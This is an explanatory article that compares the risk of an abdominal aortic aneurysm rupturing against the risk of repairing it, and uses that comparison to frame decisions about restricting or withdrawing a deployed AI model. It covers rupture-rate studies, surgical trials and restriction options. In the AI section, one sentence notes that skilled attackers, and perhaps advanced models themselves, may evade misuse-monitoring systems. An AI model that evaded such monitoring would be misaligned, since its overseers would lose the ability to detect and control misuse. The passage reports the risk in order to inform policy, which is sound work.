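# Aneurysm rupture risk, the risk of surgery, and when to restrict an AI model

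## What is being compared, in surgery and in AI deployment?

An ultrasound scan shows that a 70-year-old man has an abdominal aortic aneurysm (AAA), a widening of the main artery in the abdomen. It is 5.2 cm across, and he has no symptoms. The aneurysm may burst one day, and if it does he will probably die. A surgeon can repair it before then, but surgeons usually wait until an aneurysm reaches 5.5 cm, so his doctors will probably advise him to wait and have more scans. Waiting carries a small chance of sudden death every year, while surgery carries a small chance of death within weeks but then removes most of the danger from the aneurysm.

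AI companies and governments face a similar choice. A model that millions of people use might one day help someone do serious harm, but taking it away also does harm, some of it immediately. Surgeons have an established way to compare the risk of waiting with the risk of acting, using numbers. Whether it works for AI models depends on what each side of the comparison includes.

### The aneurysm and its repair

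An abdominal aortic aneurysm (AAA) forms where the wall of the aorta loses elastic tissue and muscle cells, weakens and bulges. *Abdominal aortic aneurysm* (2020), a guideline from NICE, the body that advises England's health service, defines one as a bulge at least 3 cm across, or one and a half times the artery's normal width. Most AAAs cause no symptoms, and doctors often find them while looking for something else. Data from the national screening programme, which enrols men at 65, suggest that about 1.3 percent of them have one. AAAs are about six times less common in women but rupture at a higher rate.

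Aneurysms grow over years, and doctors cannot predict how fast one will grow in a given person. Many small aneurysms never become dangerous. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Hertzer, 2017) describes a study that followed 15,792 people for a median of 22.5 years. At age 45, the estimated lifetime risk of an abdominal aortic aneurysm was 5.6 percent, but the risk of rupture or planned repair was 1.6 percent.

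When an aneurysm ruptures, blood escapes from the aorta into the abdomen and blood pressure collapses. *Delay in Surgery for Ruptured Aortic Aneurysm in Hemodynamically Stable Patients* puts mortality without emergency surgery at nearly 100 percent, a figure that covers aneurysms of both the chest and the abdomen. According to *AAA Revisited*, the tear opens toward the back in about four cases out of five, and the surrounding tissue there may hold the bleeding in for a while. That may be why some patients reach a hospital, though many do not. From 2005 to 2012, AAAs killed 39,740 people in the United Kingdom, but hospitals there admitted only 17,253 patients with a ruptured one. Hertzer infers that over half of British patients with ruptures, and about a third of American ones, died on the way to the hospital or soon after they arrived.

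Surgeons have become better at saving patients who reach the hospital with a ruptured aneurysm. The *Brazilian Society for Angiology and Vascular Surgery guidelines on abdominal aortic aneurysm* give an in-hospital mortality of 20 to 30 percent, down from a historical 50 percent. That figure excludes people who die before reaching a hospital. *AAA Revisited* puts mortality across all ruptures at 65 to 80 percent.

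Elective repair is an operation that surgeon and patient plan before the aneurysm ruptures. In open repair, the surgeon cuts into the abdomen and replaces the widened stretch of aorta with a synthetic tube, sewn in place. In endovascular aneurysm repair (EVAR), the surgeon passes a folded graft through an artery in the groin into the aneurysm, where it opens and lines the vessel so that blood no longer presses on the weak wall. Not everyone has suitable arteries for EVAR. In one analysis of 1,063 scans that Hertzer cites, only 32 percent of men and 12 percent of women met all three of the manufacturers' main anatomical criteria, although surgeons can adapt the procedure for many of the rest.

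Patients are much more likely to survive the first month after EVAR than after open surgery, but EVAR leads to more problems later. EVAR-1, a British trial, randomly assigned 1,252 patients to one of the two operations. Within 30 days, 1.8 percent of the EVAR group had died, against 4.3 percent of the open-surgery group. By eight years, overall mortality was 42 percent in both groups. By 15 years, 5.0 percent of the EVAR group had suffered a rupture, against 0.8 percent of the open-surgery group, and 26 percent had needed a further procedure, against 12 percent. A single figure for "the risk of the operation" therefore leaves out how the comparison changes over time, and a patient who looks only at the first month will see the results most favorable to EVAR.

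### Rates, totals and expected harm

That first-month figure is the operative mortality, the share of patients who die within a fixed period after an operation, usually 30 or 90 days. The figure depends on the period chosen. In the open-surgery group of EVAR-1, it was 4.3 percent at 30 days but 6.0 percent counting every death before discharge. Mortality also varies by surgeon, so the 70-year-old has good reason to ask who will be operating. In New York State between 2000 and 2011, it was 3.6 percent for the surgeons who did the most open repairs and 6.4 percent for those who did the fewest.

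The aneurysm, by contrast, could rupture at any time. Doctors express this danger as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a harmful event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In two large trials of small aneurysms, the rupture rate among patients who waited under observation was about 1.0 percent a year in the British trial and about 0.6 percent in the American one.

One percent a year sounds like very little, and people easily hear it as one percent in total. The total is the cumulative risk, the chance that the event happens at some point within a stated period. To get through ten years without a rupture, the man has to get through each of the ten, with a 99 percent chance every time. His ten-year risk is therefore

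1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 percent.

This sum holds the hazard steady, and an aneurysm that grows becomes more likely to burst. Suppose the yearly hazard rose from 1 percent to 2, 3, 4 and then 5 percent. The five-year risk would be about 14 percent, where a constant 1 percent gives 4.9. The sum also assumes that nothing else kills him, which at 70 is optimistic. A competing risk is another cause of death that removes a person before the event under study can happen. If heart disease, cancer and the rest kill 5 percent of men like him each year, and the hazard of rupture stays at 1 percent, his ten-year chance of a rupture falls from 9.6 percent to about 7.7. (The growth and mortality figures here are invented, to show the direction in which each correction pushes.)

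To compare waiting with surgery, he needs a common measure. The usual one is expected harm, which is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it is. The simplest version counts only deaths. If 100 men wait five years with a 1 percent annual hazard of rupture, and 80 percent of ruptures are fatal, about 3.9 of them die of a rupture. If all 100 had open surgery now, with an operative mortality of 4 percent, 4 would die. The two totals are almost equal, but the surgical deaths occur in the first weeks while the ruptures are spread over five years, so the men who wait lose fewer years of life within that period. Over a longer period, they could lose more.

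Under surveillance, the man has repeated scans, and his surgeon offers repair if the aneurysm reaches a threshold. NICE also advises doctors to consider repair if an aneurysm starts to cause symptoms, or if it is over 4.0 cm and has grown by more than 1 cm in a year. In the UK Small Aneurysm Trial, 61 percent of the surveillance group had undergone repair by the time average follow-up reached 4.6 years. So for most of those patients, the choice was between an operation now and an operation later. The sum for the 100 men leaves out the deaths from those later operations, which a fair account of waiting has to include. It also leaves out the ruptures that timely repair prevents.

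### The decision about an AI model

In the AI case, a company runs a model on its own computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. After release, testers or users find that the model can help with something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. The company can leave the model in use, limit access to it or withdraw it.

Governments can also force or press a company to restrict a model. Under *Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of the AI company's new models, and that the company then switched both models off for every customer.

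Restriction means any limit on who may use a model or for what, including full withdrawal. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options into five kinds. A developer can block certain users or admit only approved ones; cap the number of requests users send; remove abilities, for instance by filtering out code that looks like malware; forbid particular uses; or shut the model down. It can also combine these. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company caps requests for all its customers except a few whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services.

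Withholding comes earlier, when a developer has a finished model and does not offer it to the public. It can be partial. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, partner companies and over 40 other organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software flaws, but the general public could not. Staging means widening access in steps as the developer learns more. In this case, Anthropic released a public version with added safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

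*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the policy researcher Solaiman's description of release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with a trade-off between control and openness at every point. A software developer quoted in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would release a model in stages, first publishing research papers, then opening an interface, and finally releasing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The last step differs from the others because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such open models from their scheme because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

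*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed an early way to match restrictions to danger, with four settings. If an assessment finds severe risks to public safety extremely unlikely, the developer releases the model with no extra limits. If it finds no severe risks but leaves notable uncertainty, the developer releases the model cautiously and monitors it. If some uses would be very dangerous and others are safe, the developer adds guardrails, such as identity checks on customers and close monitoring. If the risks are severe and the developer cannot reduce them with enough confidence, it does not release the model. A surgeon who worked this way would operate on every large aneurysm without asking whether the patient could survive the operation, because all four settings depend on how dangerous the model is and how well the developer knows that danger, and not on the harm that restricting it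 could do.

Restricting a model can also do harm. O'Brien and colleagues note that a shutdown can break products that other firms have built on the model, which in some industries could cause deaths or serious economic damage. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that companies providing access to models gather evidence on such harms before they decide, including how often their controls refuse legitimate security teams in an emergency and how many users move to substitute services. The number who move matters because a user who switches to an equally capable model loses little, and a malicious user who does so is barely delayed.

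### Matching the parts

Expected harm has a legal counterpart in *Article 3* of the AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. With that as the common measure, the parts of the two decisions correspond as follows.

| Part of the decision | Aneurysm | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What people measure | Diameter | Measured capability |
| What they fear | Rupture | Serious harm |
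| How they intervene | Repair | Restriction |
| What the intervention costs | Operative mortality | Cost of restriction |
| How they keep watch | Scans | Monitoring |

This match is a proposal to be tested, and some rows look sounder than others. Growth fits quite well, because it makes old measurements out of date in both cases. An aneurysm can widen between scans, and a model can become more capable after release, even if its developer changes nothing, because users find new ways to prompt it or connect it to tools.

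The comparison in the row for harm is looser. A rupture is one kind of event, and its worst outcome is one death. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers a person's death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Anyone adding these up has to decide how much of one equals how much of another. Surgeons can avoid much of that problem because they can measure the harm from both the operation and the rupture in deaths.

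Monitoring an AI model for misuse is also harder than scanning an aneurysm, which cannot try to avoid detection. O'Brien and colleagues warn that skilled attackers, and perhaps advanced models themselves, may evade the monitoring systems.

The two cases also differ in who bears the risks. The man with the aneurysm faces both dangers himself, and NICE says that he and his clinician should make the decision together. When a company restricts a model, much of the loss falls on its customers. The people whom the restriction protects may never have used the model or heard of it, so no single person can accept the trade-off on behalf of both groups.

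The cautious choice may also differ between the two cases. A patient cannot undo surgery, which is a reason to wait while the risk of rupture is low. A company can lift a restriction on a model it hosts, but it cannot undo the release of the weights, so the same reasoning favours withholding them.

But the comparison depends mostly on the first row. Diameter is useful to a surgeon because researchers have followed people with aneurysms of different sizes and counted how many ruptured. A capability score could be useful in the same way only if we knew how it related to serious harm.

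## Where do the rupture rates in the tables come from?

Most published rupture rates for large aneurysms come from people who refused surgery or were too ill for it, because surgeons repair most large aneurysms. Finding the rate for each size would require scanning thousands of people, repairing none of their aneurysms and counting the ruptures, which nobody has done for large aneurysms. *Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance* (Oliver-Williams, Sweeting and colleagues, 2019) reports that no trial had randomly assigned men with aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.5 cm to surgery or observation, because vascular surgeons were not uncertain enough about which was better. For small aneurysms, researchers can use the records of patients under surveillance, who are far more numerous.

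### Estimates before there were counts

In the 1990s, patients with large aneurysms had to rely on their surgeon's judgment. In *Risk of rupture of large abdominal aortic aneurysms*, Lederle (1996) asked vascular surgeons across the United States how likely a large aneurysm was to rupture within a year. The median answer from 257 practising surgeons was 20 percent for a 6.5 cm aneurysm and 30 percent for a 7.5 cm one, but a third of them put the risk at 7.5 cm at 50 percent or more. Lederle thought the answers were generally much higher than the published data could support, and blamed the disagreement on a shortage of data.

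Merck Manuals' *Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Size and Rupture Risk* still includes a table from *Guidelines for the treatment of abdominal aortic aneurysms*, which Brewster, Cronenwett and colleagues (2003) wrote for a committee of two American vascular surgery societies. In that table, the yearly risk of rupture is zero below 4 cm, 0.5 to 5 percent from 4.0 to 4.9 cm, 3 to 15 percent from 5.0 to 5.9 cm, 10 to 20 percent from 6.0 to 6.9 cm, 20 to 40 percent from 7.0 to 7.9 cm, and 30 to 50 percent above 8 cm.

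The range from 5.0 to 5.9 cm matters most because doctors and patients find the decision hardest there. The table puts a patient with a 3 percent yearly risk of rupture in the same row as one with a 15 percent yearly risk, though their chances of a rupture within five years are 14 percent and 56 percent.

### The counts, by diameter

Lederle and colleagues later collected better data for *Rupture rate of large abdominal aortic aneurysms* (2002). They followed 198 US veterans with aneurysms of at least 5.5 cm who had refused repair or were too ill for it. Within a year, 9.4 percent of the aneurysms that started at 5.5 to 5.9 cm had probably ruptured, as had 32.5 percent of those that started at 7 cm or more. The aneurysms kept growing during the study, and much of the extra risk for those that started between 6.5 and 7.9 cm came from the chance of reaching 8 cm, after which about a quarter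 ruptured within six months.

Some later studies of large aneurysms found much lower rates. Parkinson and colleagues (2015), in *Rupture rates of untreated large abdominal aortic aneurysms*, pooled 11 studies of 1,514 patients who did not have repair, with 347 ruptures. They estimated that 3.5 percent of aneurysms measuring 5.5 to 6.0 cm rupture each year, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 8.7 percent. A rupture rate cannot be negative, so the data fit anything from no ruptures to nearly the rate Lederle and colleagues found. The intervals for the three size groups also overlap so much that these pooled rates alone could not show that bigger aneurysms rupture more often.

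*The natural history of large abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Lancaster and colleagues, 2021) used an American registry of 3,248 patients with aneurysms of at least 5.5 cm in men or 5.0 cm in women. Their average age was almost 84. Among patients with aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm, 2.2 percent had a rupture within three years. If spread evenly, that is about 0.7 percent a year, less than a tenth of the rate among the veterans.

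The most precise rupture rates for aneurysms below 5.5 cm come from the English screening programme. Oliver-Williams and colleagues followed 18,652 men and recorded 31 ruptures in 50,103 person-years (one person-year is one man followed for one year). The rate was 0.03 percent a year for aneurysms of 3.0 to 4.4 cm and 0.28 percent for those of 4.5 to 5.4 cm. It was 0.40 percent for those of 5.0 to 5.4 cm, just below the size at which the programme refers men to a surgeon. The researchers moved each man into the next size group as his aneurysm grew, so each rate covers only the time when men's aneurysms were in that size range.

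Leone, Broda and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death*, combined 14 studies that began following patients after 2000, with 25,040 patients. Over a little more than two years, 0.3 percent of small aneurysms and 25.7 percent of large ones ruptured. These figures are also totals for the whole follow-up period. Dividing the 25.7 percent by the average follow-up gives about 12 ruptures per 100 person-years, which is close to the veterans' rates. But only four studies supplied the data on large aneurysms, and Leone and colleagues warn that patients unfit for surgery are overrepresented in that data.

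The table below gives the rates in percent a year unless a cell states another period, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Source | Patients and design | Just below 5.5 cm | 5.5–6.0 cm | 6–7 cm | Over 7 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewster and colleagues | Committee's ranges | 3–15 | 3–15 | 10–20 | 20–40 (up to 7.9 cm) |
| Lederle and colleagues | 198 veterans without planned repair, followed for 1.5 years on average | – | 9.4 | 10.2 | 32.5 |
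| Parkinson and colleagues | 1,514 untreated patients, 11 studies pooled | – | 3.5 (−1.6 to 8.7) | 4.1 (−0.7 to 9.0) | 6.3 (−1.8 to 14.3) |
| Oliver-Williams and colleagues | 18,652 men under surveillance in England | 0.40 (0.22 to 0.73) | – | – | – |
| Lancaster and colleagues | 3,248 patients in a US registry | 3.4 in 3 years (women only) | 2.2 in 3 years | 6.0 in 3 years | 18.4 in 3 years |
| Leone and colleagues | 25,040 patients, 14 studies pooled | 0.3 in 2.3 years (0.0 to 1.0), all sizes from 3.0 cm | 25.7 in 2.2 years (18.0 to 34.3), all sizes above 5.5 cm | same figure | same figure |

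### The figure of 1 percent a year

Doctors often quote a rupture risk of 1 percent a year for an aneurysm below 5.5 cm. The figure has at least two sources, one of which is the pair of British and American trials of small aneurysms. The American rate, the lower of the two, may be slightly too high. Thompson, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the growth and rupture rates*, re-examined the American trial's 11 ruptures and found that surgeons had discovered two of them during planned operations, as small holes sealed by a clot or a thin layer of tissue. Two professors of vascular surgery decided that these should not count as ruptures.

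The other source is a study of patients whom doctors considered unfit for surgery. Schanzer and Oderich (2021), in *Management of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms*, still cite its rupture rate of 1 percent a year for men with aneurysms of 5.0 to 5.9 cm. For men with aneurysms of 6 cm or more, the study found a rate of 14.1 percent. Both sources give the 1 percent rate, but for different groups of patients, and the second group includes men whose aneurysms were large enough for repair.

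An annual rupture rate of 1 percent is probably too high for men under surveillance today. The English rate for aneurysms just below 5.5 cm is less than half that, and the upper limit of its confidence interval is 0.73 percent. Using 0.4 percent instead of 1 percent in the earlier calculation for 100 men who wait five years would lower the expected deaths from rupture from 3.9 to about 1.6, compared with 4 deaths from immediate open surgery.

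The English programme may have a low rate partly because it scans men every three months once their aneurysms reach 4.5 cm, and refers nearly all those whose aneurysms measure 5.5 cm or more within a day of the measurement. Most of the men were 65 when they joined, and the programme does not screen women, whose aneurysms rupture more often. Better drugs might have helped too, although Thompson and colleagues found no class of heart or blood-pressure drug that had a major effect on growth or rupture.

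Some older studies also reported low rates. Thompson and colleagues found seven older studies with usable rates for aneurysms between 3.0 and 5.5 cm. Two reported rates above 1 per 100 person-years, and the other five reported rates below 0.5.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The yearly rupture rate is 0.40 percent for the English men with aneurysms just below 5.5 cm and 9.4 percent for the American veterans with aneurysms just above it, more than twenty times as high. Oliver-Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that the danger suddenly becomes acute at 5.5 cm. In data on 15,475 patients with small aneurysms, Thompson and colleagues found that the rupture rate doubled with every extra 0.5 cm. At that pace, 0.40 percent would become only about 0.8 percent in the next size group, so most of the gap must have other causes.

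People who are too ill for surgery may also have aneurysms that rupture more easily. In *A large proportion of patients with small ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysms*, Siika, Lindquist Liljeqvist and colleagues (2019) found chronic lung disease in 35 percent of patients in and around Stockholm whose aneurysms had ruptured at 6 cm or less, against 15 percent of those whose aneurysms had ruptured at a larger size. The two diseases may be related, since both break down the tissue that gives an organ its structure. If so, a rupture rate from patients who are unfit for surgery will be too high for a fit man with an aneurysm of the same size.

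Repair, by contrast, lowers the estimates. Surgeons operate sooner on aneurysms that hurt or grow quickly, so those that remain under observation are probably safer than average. In England, the programme referred 83 men before their aneurysms reached 5.5 cm, usually for reasons such as tenderness, rapid growth or a second aneurysm in a nearby artery. Some of those aneurysms might have ruptured within a few months, but the count excludes ruptures after referral.

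Repair also changes what a cumulative risk means. Lancaster and colleagues treated repair and death from other causes as competing events, so a patient who had surgery in the second month could no longer add a rupture to the three-year total. If the true hazard of rupture is 3 percent a year, and repair and other deaths remove half of the remaining patients each year, about 3.7 percent of the original group will have a rupture within three years. Without repair or deaths from other causes, the figure would be about 8.6 percent.

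Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. A hospital can use the lower one to estimate how many ruptures to expect among patients who receive the usual care. A man deciding about surgery needs to know his risk of rupture if he never has it. That estimate should be lower if he is likely to die of something else first, since a repair would then do him no good, but other patients' repairs should not lower it, since he is deciding whether to have one himself. The 2.2 percent from the American registry is therefore probably too low for him, and the size of the error depends on how many patients left the group through surgery and how soon.

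Patients with aneurysms often die of other causes. More than half of the veterans died during follow-up, which averaged a year and a half, and Parkinson and colleagues found that untreated patients were more likely to die of something else than of a rupture. In England, 952 men under surveillance died of other or unknown causes, and 29 died of a rupture.

Those cause-of-death figures are uncertain too. When an old man collapses at home, a ruptured aneurysm can look like a heart attack, and an autopsy may be the only way to tell them apart. Doctors performed autopsies on 46 percent of the veterans who died, so Lederle and colleagues called their 45 cases "probable" ruptures. Doctors may blame a known aneurysm for a sudden death it did not cause, or miss a rupture because they did not know the patient had an aneurysm.

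Older studies often don't give enough detail for readers to check their rupture counts. Thompson and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of small aneurysms. None stated its criteria for diagnosing a rupture, and only two explained how they had looked for ruptures. The English data are better, though the cause of death was unknown for 103 men. Even if all of them had died of a rupture, the rupture rate across all aneurysm sizes would rise from 0.06 to only about 0.27 per 100 person-years.

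Finally, the measured diameter depends on the method. The English programme uses ultrasound and measures between the inner surfaces of the artery wall, which usually gives a figure about 0.5 cm smaller than a CT scan does. An aneurysm of 5.2 cm in the English data might be 5.7 cm on CT. If the rupture rate doubles every half centimetre, a doctor who mixes up the two scales will misjudge the rate by a factor of two.

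Even specialists who use the same scans can disagree about an aneurysm's diameter. When two of the Stockholm researchers measured aneurysms on CT, their results differed by 3.3 mm on average. In the American registry, the most common reason for delaying repair by more than a year was that the surgeon and the radiologist had measured different diameters.

None of these studies directly gives the rupture risk for a fit man with a 5.7 cm aneurysm. The veterans' 9.4 percent is probably too high for him because they were ill or had refused treatment. The registry's 0.7 percent is probably too low because repair and death prevented some ruptures. The low English rate just below 5.5 cm suggests that his risk is nearer the lower figure, but this is an inference from men with smaller aneurysms, since nobody has followed a large group of fit men with aneurysms his size without operating on them.

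### Why diameter is only a proxy

An aneurysm ruptures when the stress on some part of its wall exceeds the strength of the wall there, as Krishna, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Factors and Mouse Models of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Rupture*, explain. Diameter affects the first of these. According to Laplace's law, the tension in the wall of a tube is

T = P × r,

where P is the pressure across the wall and r is the radius. Dividing the tension by the thickness of the wall gives the stress. So a wider aneurysm is under more stress than a narrow one with the same blood pressure and the same wall.

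But the law does not include the strength of the wall, and the rupture rate grows much faster than the tension. Between 3.5 and 5.0 cm, the tension rises by 43 percent, while the rupture rate doubles three times, an eightfold increase. This may be because the wall becomes thinner and weaker as it stretches, because many walls are so close to their limit that a little more stress breaks them, or both.

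Two people with aneurysms of the same diameter can face quite different risks of rupture. Thompson and colleagues found that current smokers had about twice the rupture rate of other patients, after allowing for diameter, and that the rate rose with blood pressure. Krishna and colleagues found that veterans whose aneurysms grew faster had more ruptures, but this was no longer true once the researchers allowed for initial diameter.

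Researchers have tried to measure the danger more directly by using a computer model to estimate, from a CT scan, the stress and strength at each point of the wall. They divide the stress by the strength, and the highest ratio is the peak wall rupture index. Siika and colleagues compared small ruptured aneurysms with intact ones of nearly the same diameter, in patients of the same sex and similar age. The average index was 0.43 in the ruptured group and 0.35 in the intact group, but peak stress alone did not clearly differ.

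The researchers in that comparison used scans from after the rupture, which may have changed the shape of the aneurysm, and they did not have each patient's actual wall strength or normal blood pressure. *Peak wall rupture index is associated with risk of rupture* avoids the problem with scan timing, because its 67 patients had scans before their aneurysms ruptured, typically about two years before. The index was associated with the risk of rupture regardless of the patient's sex or the size of the aneurysm. However, everyone in the main analysis eventually had a rupture, so the study is better evidence about which aneurysms rupture sooner than about which never rupture. Surgeons still rely on diameter, which is easy to measure and for which they have decades of data.

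### Women's higher risk

At the same diameter, a woman's aneurysm is much more likely to rupture than a man's. Thompson and colleagues found that the rate for small aneurysms was almost four times as high in women. The study that Schanzer and Oderich cite found yearly rates of 3.9 percent for women and 1.0 percent for men between 5.0 and 5.9 cm, which is about the same ratio. At 6.1 to 7.0 cm, Lancaster and colleagues found a three-year risk of 12.8 percent in women and 4.5 percent in men, a ratio closer to three.

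If the rupture rate doubles every 0.5 cm, a fourfold difference in rate corresponds to about 1 cm of diameter. *Atherosclerotic Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms on Computed Tomography Angiography* gives a slightly larger gap, with a 4.2 cm aneurysm in a woman rupturing about as often as a 5.5 cm aneurysm in a man.

The most likely explanation is that women usually have a smaller aorta, so a 5 cm aneurysm has stretched a woman's artery further from its normal width and the disease is more advanced. The Stockholm data fit this explanation. Women's aneurysms ruptured at an average of 7.3 cm and men's at 8.3 cm, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers divided diameter by body surface area. Weaker artery walls may also contribute.

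Guidelines commonly use a lower threshold for women, usually 5.0 cm, but there is less evidence on their rupture rates. Women made up 1,117 of the 9,779 patients in the 14 studies that Thompson and colleagues reviewed, and the English programme has no data on them. Women are also more likely to die from the operation, so a higher rupture rate alone does not determine how much earlier they should have it.

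### Ruptures in small aneurysms

Surgeons who treat ruptured aneurysms regularly see small ones. In Stockholm, 14 percent of the ruptured aneurysms that Siika and colleagues could measure on CT were 6 cm or smaller, and 7 percent were 5.5 cm or smaller. Among women, 27 percent were 6 cm or smaller, compared with 10 percent among men. These percentages are shares of ruptured aneurysms, so they don't show how often small aneurysms rupture or whether surgeons should repair them earlier.

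The share of ruptures that occur in small aneurysms is different from the risk that a small aneurysm will rupture. There are far more small aneurysms than large ones, so even a very low risk produces some ruptures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region has 10,000 people with aneurysms below 5.5 cm, of whom 0.1 percent have a rupture each year, and 600 people with larger aneurysms, of whom 10 percent do. Each year, 10 people with small aneurysms and 60 with larger ones will have a rupture. Small aneurysms account for one in seven of these ruptures, but a person with a small aneurysm has only a one in 1,000 chance of a rupture that year.

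*AAAs <6 cm in men rarely rupture* (Wanhainen, 2024) reports that about 15 percent of ruptured aneurysms are below 5.5 cm, but fewer than 0.5 percent of aneurysms below 5.5 cm rupture. For every rupture at that size, more than 200 people have intact aneurysms of 5.0 to 5.5 cm.

Surgeons cannot tell in advance which of the small aneurysms will rupture, so they would have to repair all of them to prevent those ruptures. Oliver-Williams and colleagues report an in-hospital mortality of about 1.4 percent for planned repair in the United Kingdom. At that rate, repairing all 10,000 small aneurysms in the invented region would kill about 140 people and prevent 10 ruptures a year.

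## Why do surgeons usually wait until 5.5 cm?

Surgeons wait mainly because, in four randomised trials, patients who had smaller aneurysms repaired early did not live longer than patients under surveillance. None of the trials tested a threshold above 5.5 cm, so they don't show whether surgeons should wait until aneurysms are even larger. To answer that, doctors have to estimate the risk of rupture and compare it with the risk of the operation.

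A patient faces the risk of the operation once and the risk of rupture every year. A fair comparison therefore adds up the risk of rupture over a fixed period, allowing for the chance that the patient dies of something else first.

### The risk of never having surgery

Suppose a man's aneurysm has a constant hazard of rupture, h, and that all other causes of death together have a constant hazard, m. His chance of still being alive with an intact aneurysm after t years is e^(−(h+m)t), where e is about 2.718. His chance of a rupture in the brief moment that follows is h times the length of that moment. Adding up these chances from now until year T gives his chance of a rupture:

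h/(h+m) × (1 − e^(−(h+m)T)).

The part in the outer brackets is the chance that he either has a rupture or dies of something else within T years. The fraction in front is the share of those events that are ruptures. If a fraction f of ruptures are fatal, his chance of dying of one is

f × h/(h+m) × (1 − e^(−(h+m)T)).

If other causes kill 5 percent of men like him each year, 80 percent of ruptures are fatal, and he looks ten years ahead, the answer depends heavily on which rupture rate he believes.

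| Yearly hazard of rupture | Where a rate like this comes from | Chance of dying of a rupture within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | English men just below 5.5 cm | 2.5% |
| 1% | The figure doctors often quote for small aneurysms | 6% |
| 10% | Roughly the American veterans just above 5.5 cm | 41% |

### The risk of the operation

The risk of dying after surgery depends on the type of repair and, for open surgery, on age. *Considerations with Respect to Elective Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair in Older People* (Biemond, Paping and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch national records of 48,557 planned repairs and calculated 90-day mortality for those done since 2013. After open repair, it rose from under 4 percent in men below 70 to as much as 8 percent in men in their eighties. After EVAR, it was below 2 percent in men under 80. These figures are higher than some published ones, partly because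 many studies count deaths only up to 30 days.

A 70-year-old man might therefore face a risk of about 4 percent from open repair and 2 percent from EVAR. If his hazard of rupture is 10 percent a year, he should clearly have surgery, because his chance of dying of a rupture is 41 percent. If the hazard is 0.4 percent a year, that chance is 2.5 percent, which is lower than the risk of open repair but slightly higher than that of EVAR. If the hazard is 1 percent a year, the chance is 6 percent, which is higher than both.

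The break-even hazard is the rate at which the two risks are equal. When ruptures are much rarer than other deaths, the formula is close to f × h × Y, where Y = (1 − e^(−mT))/m. Y is the number of years that the man can expect to live during the period if his aneurysm never ruptures, which here is about 7.9 of the ten. For an operative mortality of p, the break-even hazard is therefore roughly

p / (f × Y).

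That comes to about 0.6 percent a year for open repair and 0.3 percent for EVAR. By this calculation, the man with the 5.2 cm aneurysm and a hazard of 0.4 percent should refuse open surgery but have EVAR now. His surgeon would probably still tell him to wait, because the calculation leaves out important factors.

### Operating now or operating later

The formula compares having surgery now with never having it, but most men under surveillance have the operation later. The 6 percent risk builds up over ten years, and a man may wait only three years before surgery. His aneurysm may become much more dangerous, but he can avoid that danger by having it repaired first.

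The calculation also counts all deaths equally, though a man who dies in surgery at 70 loses more years than one who dies of a rupture at 75. In the Dutch records, men who survived a repair lived a median of 10.1 more years if they had it at 70 and 6.2 more if they had it at 80.

A rough calculation for 100 men of 70 can include both points. If all of them have open surgery now, 4 die and lose about 10 years each, so the group loses about 40 years. If they wait three years with a 1 percent hazard, about 2.2 die of a rupture. If three-quarters of them then have the operation, another 3 die. Each man who dies of a rupture loses about 9.5 years and each who dies from the later operation loses about 9, so the group loses about 48 years. With a hazard of 0.4 percent, only 0.9 die of a rupture while waiting, and the group loses about 36 years.

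So waiting shortens the average man's life by about a month if the hazard is 1 percent, and lengthens it by two or three weeks if the hazard is 0.4 percent. For EVAR at the lower hazard, the two plans are almost equal, with 20 years lost by operating now and 22 by waiting. Factors the calculation ignores, such as nonfatal complications, could easily reverse differences this small. Vascular News' *EVAR 1 trial 15-year follow-up published* also reports that EVAR can fail late, so patients need lifelong surveillance.

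### Four trials of early repair

A trial avoids most of these assumptions by counting deaths from every cause in two similar groups of patients. In all four trials, researchers randomly assigned people with small aneurysms to early repair or surveillance. The UK Small Aneurysm Trial (UKSAT) and the American Aneurysm Detection and Management trial (ADAM) tested open surgery. The later, smaller CAESAR and PIVOTAL trials tested EVAR.

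The table uses figures that Skyscape, a medical reference publisher, compiled for the four trials. A hazard ratio above 1 means that patients died at a higher rate after early repair.

| Trial | Patients | Diameter | Early operation | Typical follow-up | Died, early repair | Died, surveillance | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKSAT | 1,090 | 4.0–5.5 cm | Open | 10 years | 63.9% | 67.3% | 0.88 (0.75–1.02) |
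| ADAM | 1,136 | 4.0–5.4 cm | Open | 4.9 years | 25.1% | 21.5% | 1.21 (0.95–1.54) |
| CAESAR | 360 | 4.1–5.4 cm | EVAR | 2.7 years | 14.5% | 10.1% | 1.32 (0.52–3.33) |
| PIVOTAL | 728 | 4–5 cm | EVAR | 1.7 years | 4.1% | 4.1% | 1.01 (0.49–2.07) |

(Skyscape gives the CAESAR ratio the other way round, as 0.76 for surveillance against repair.)

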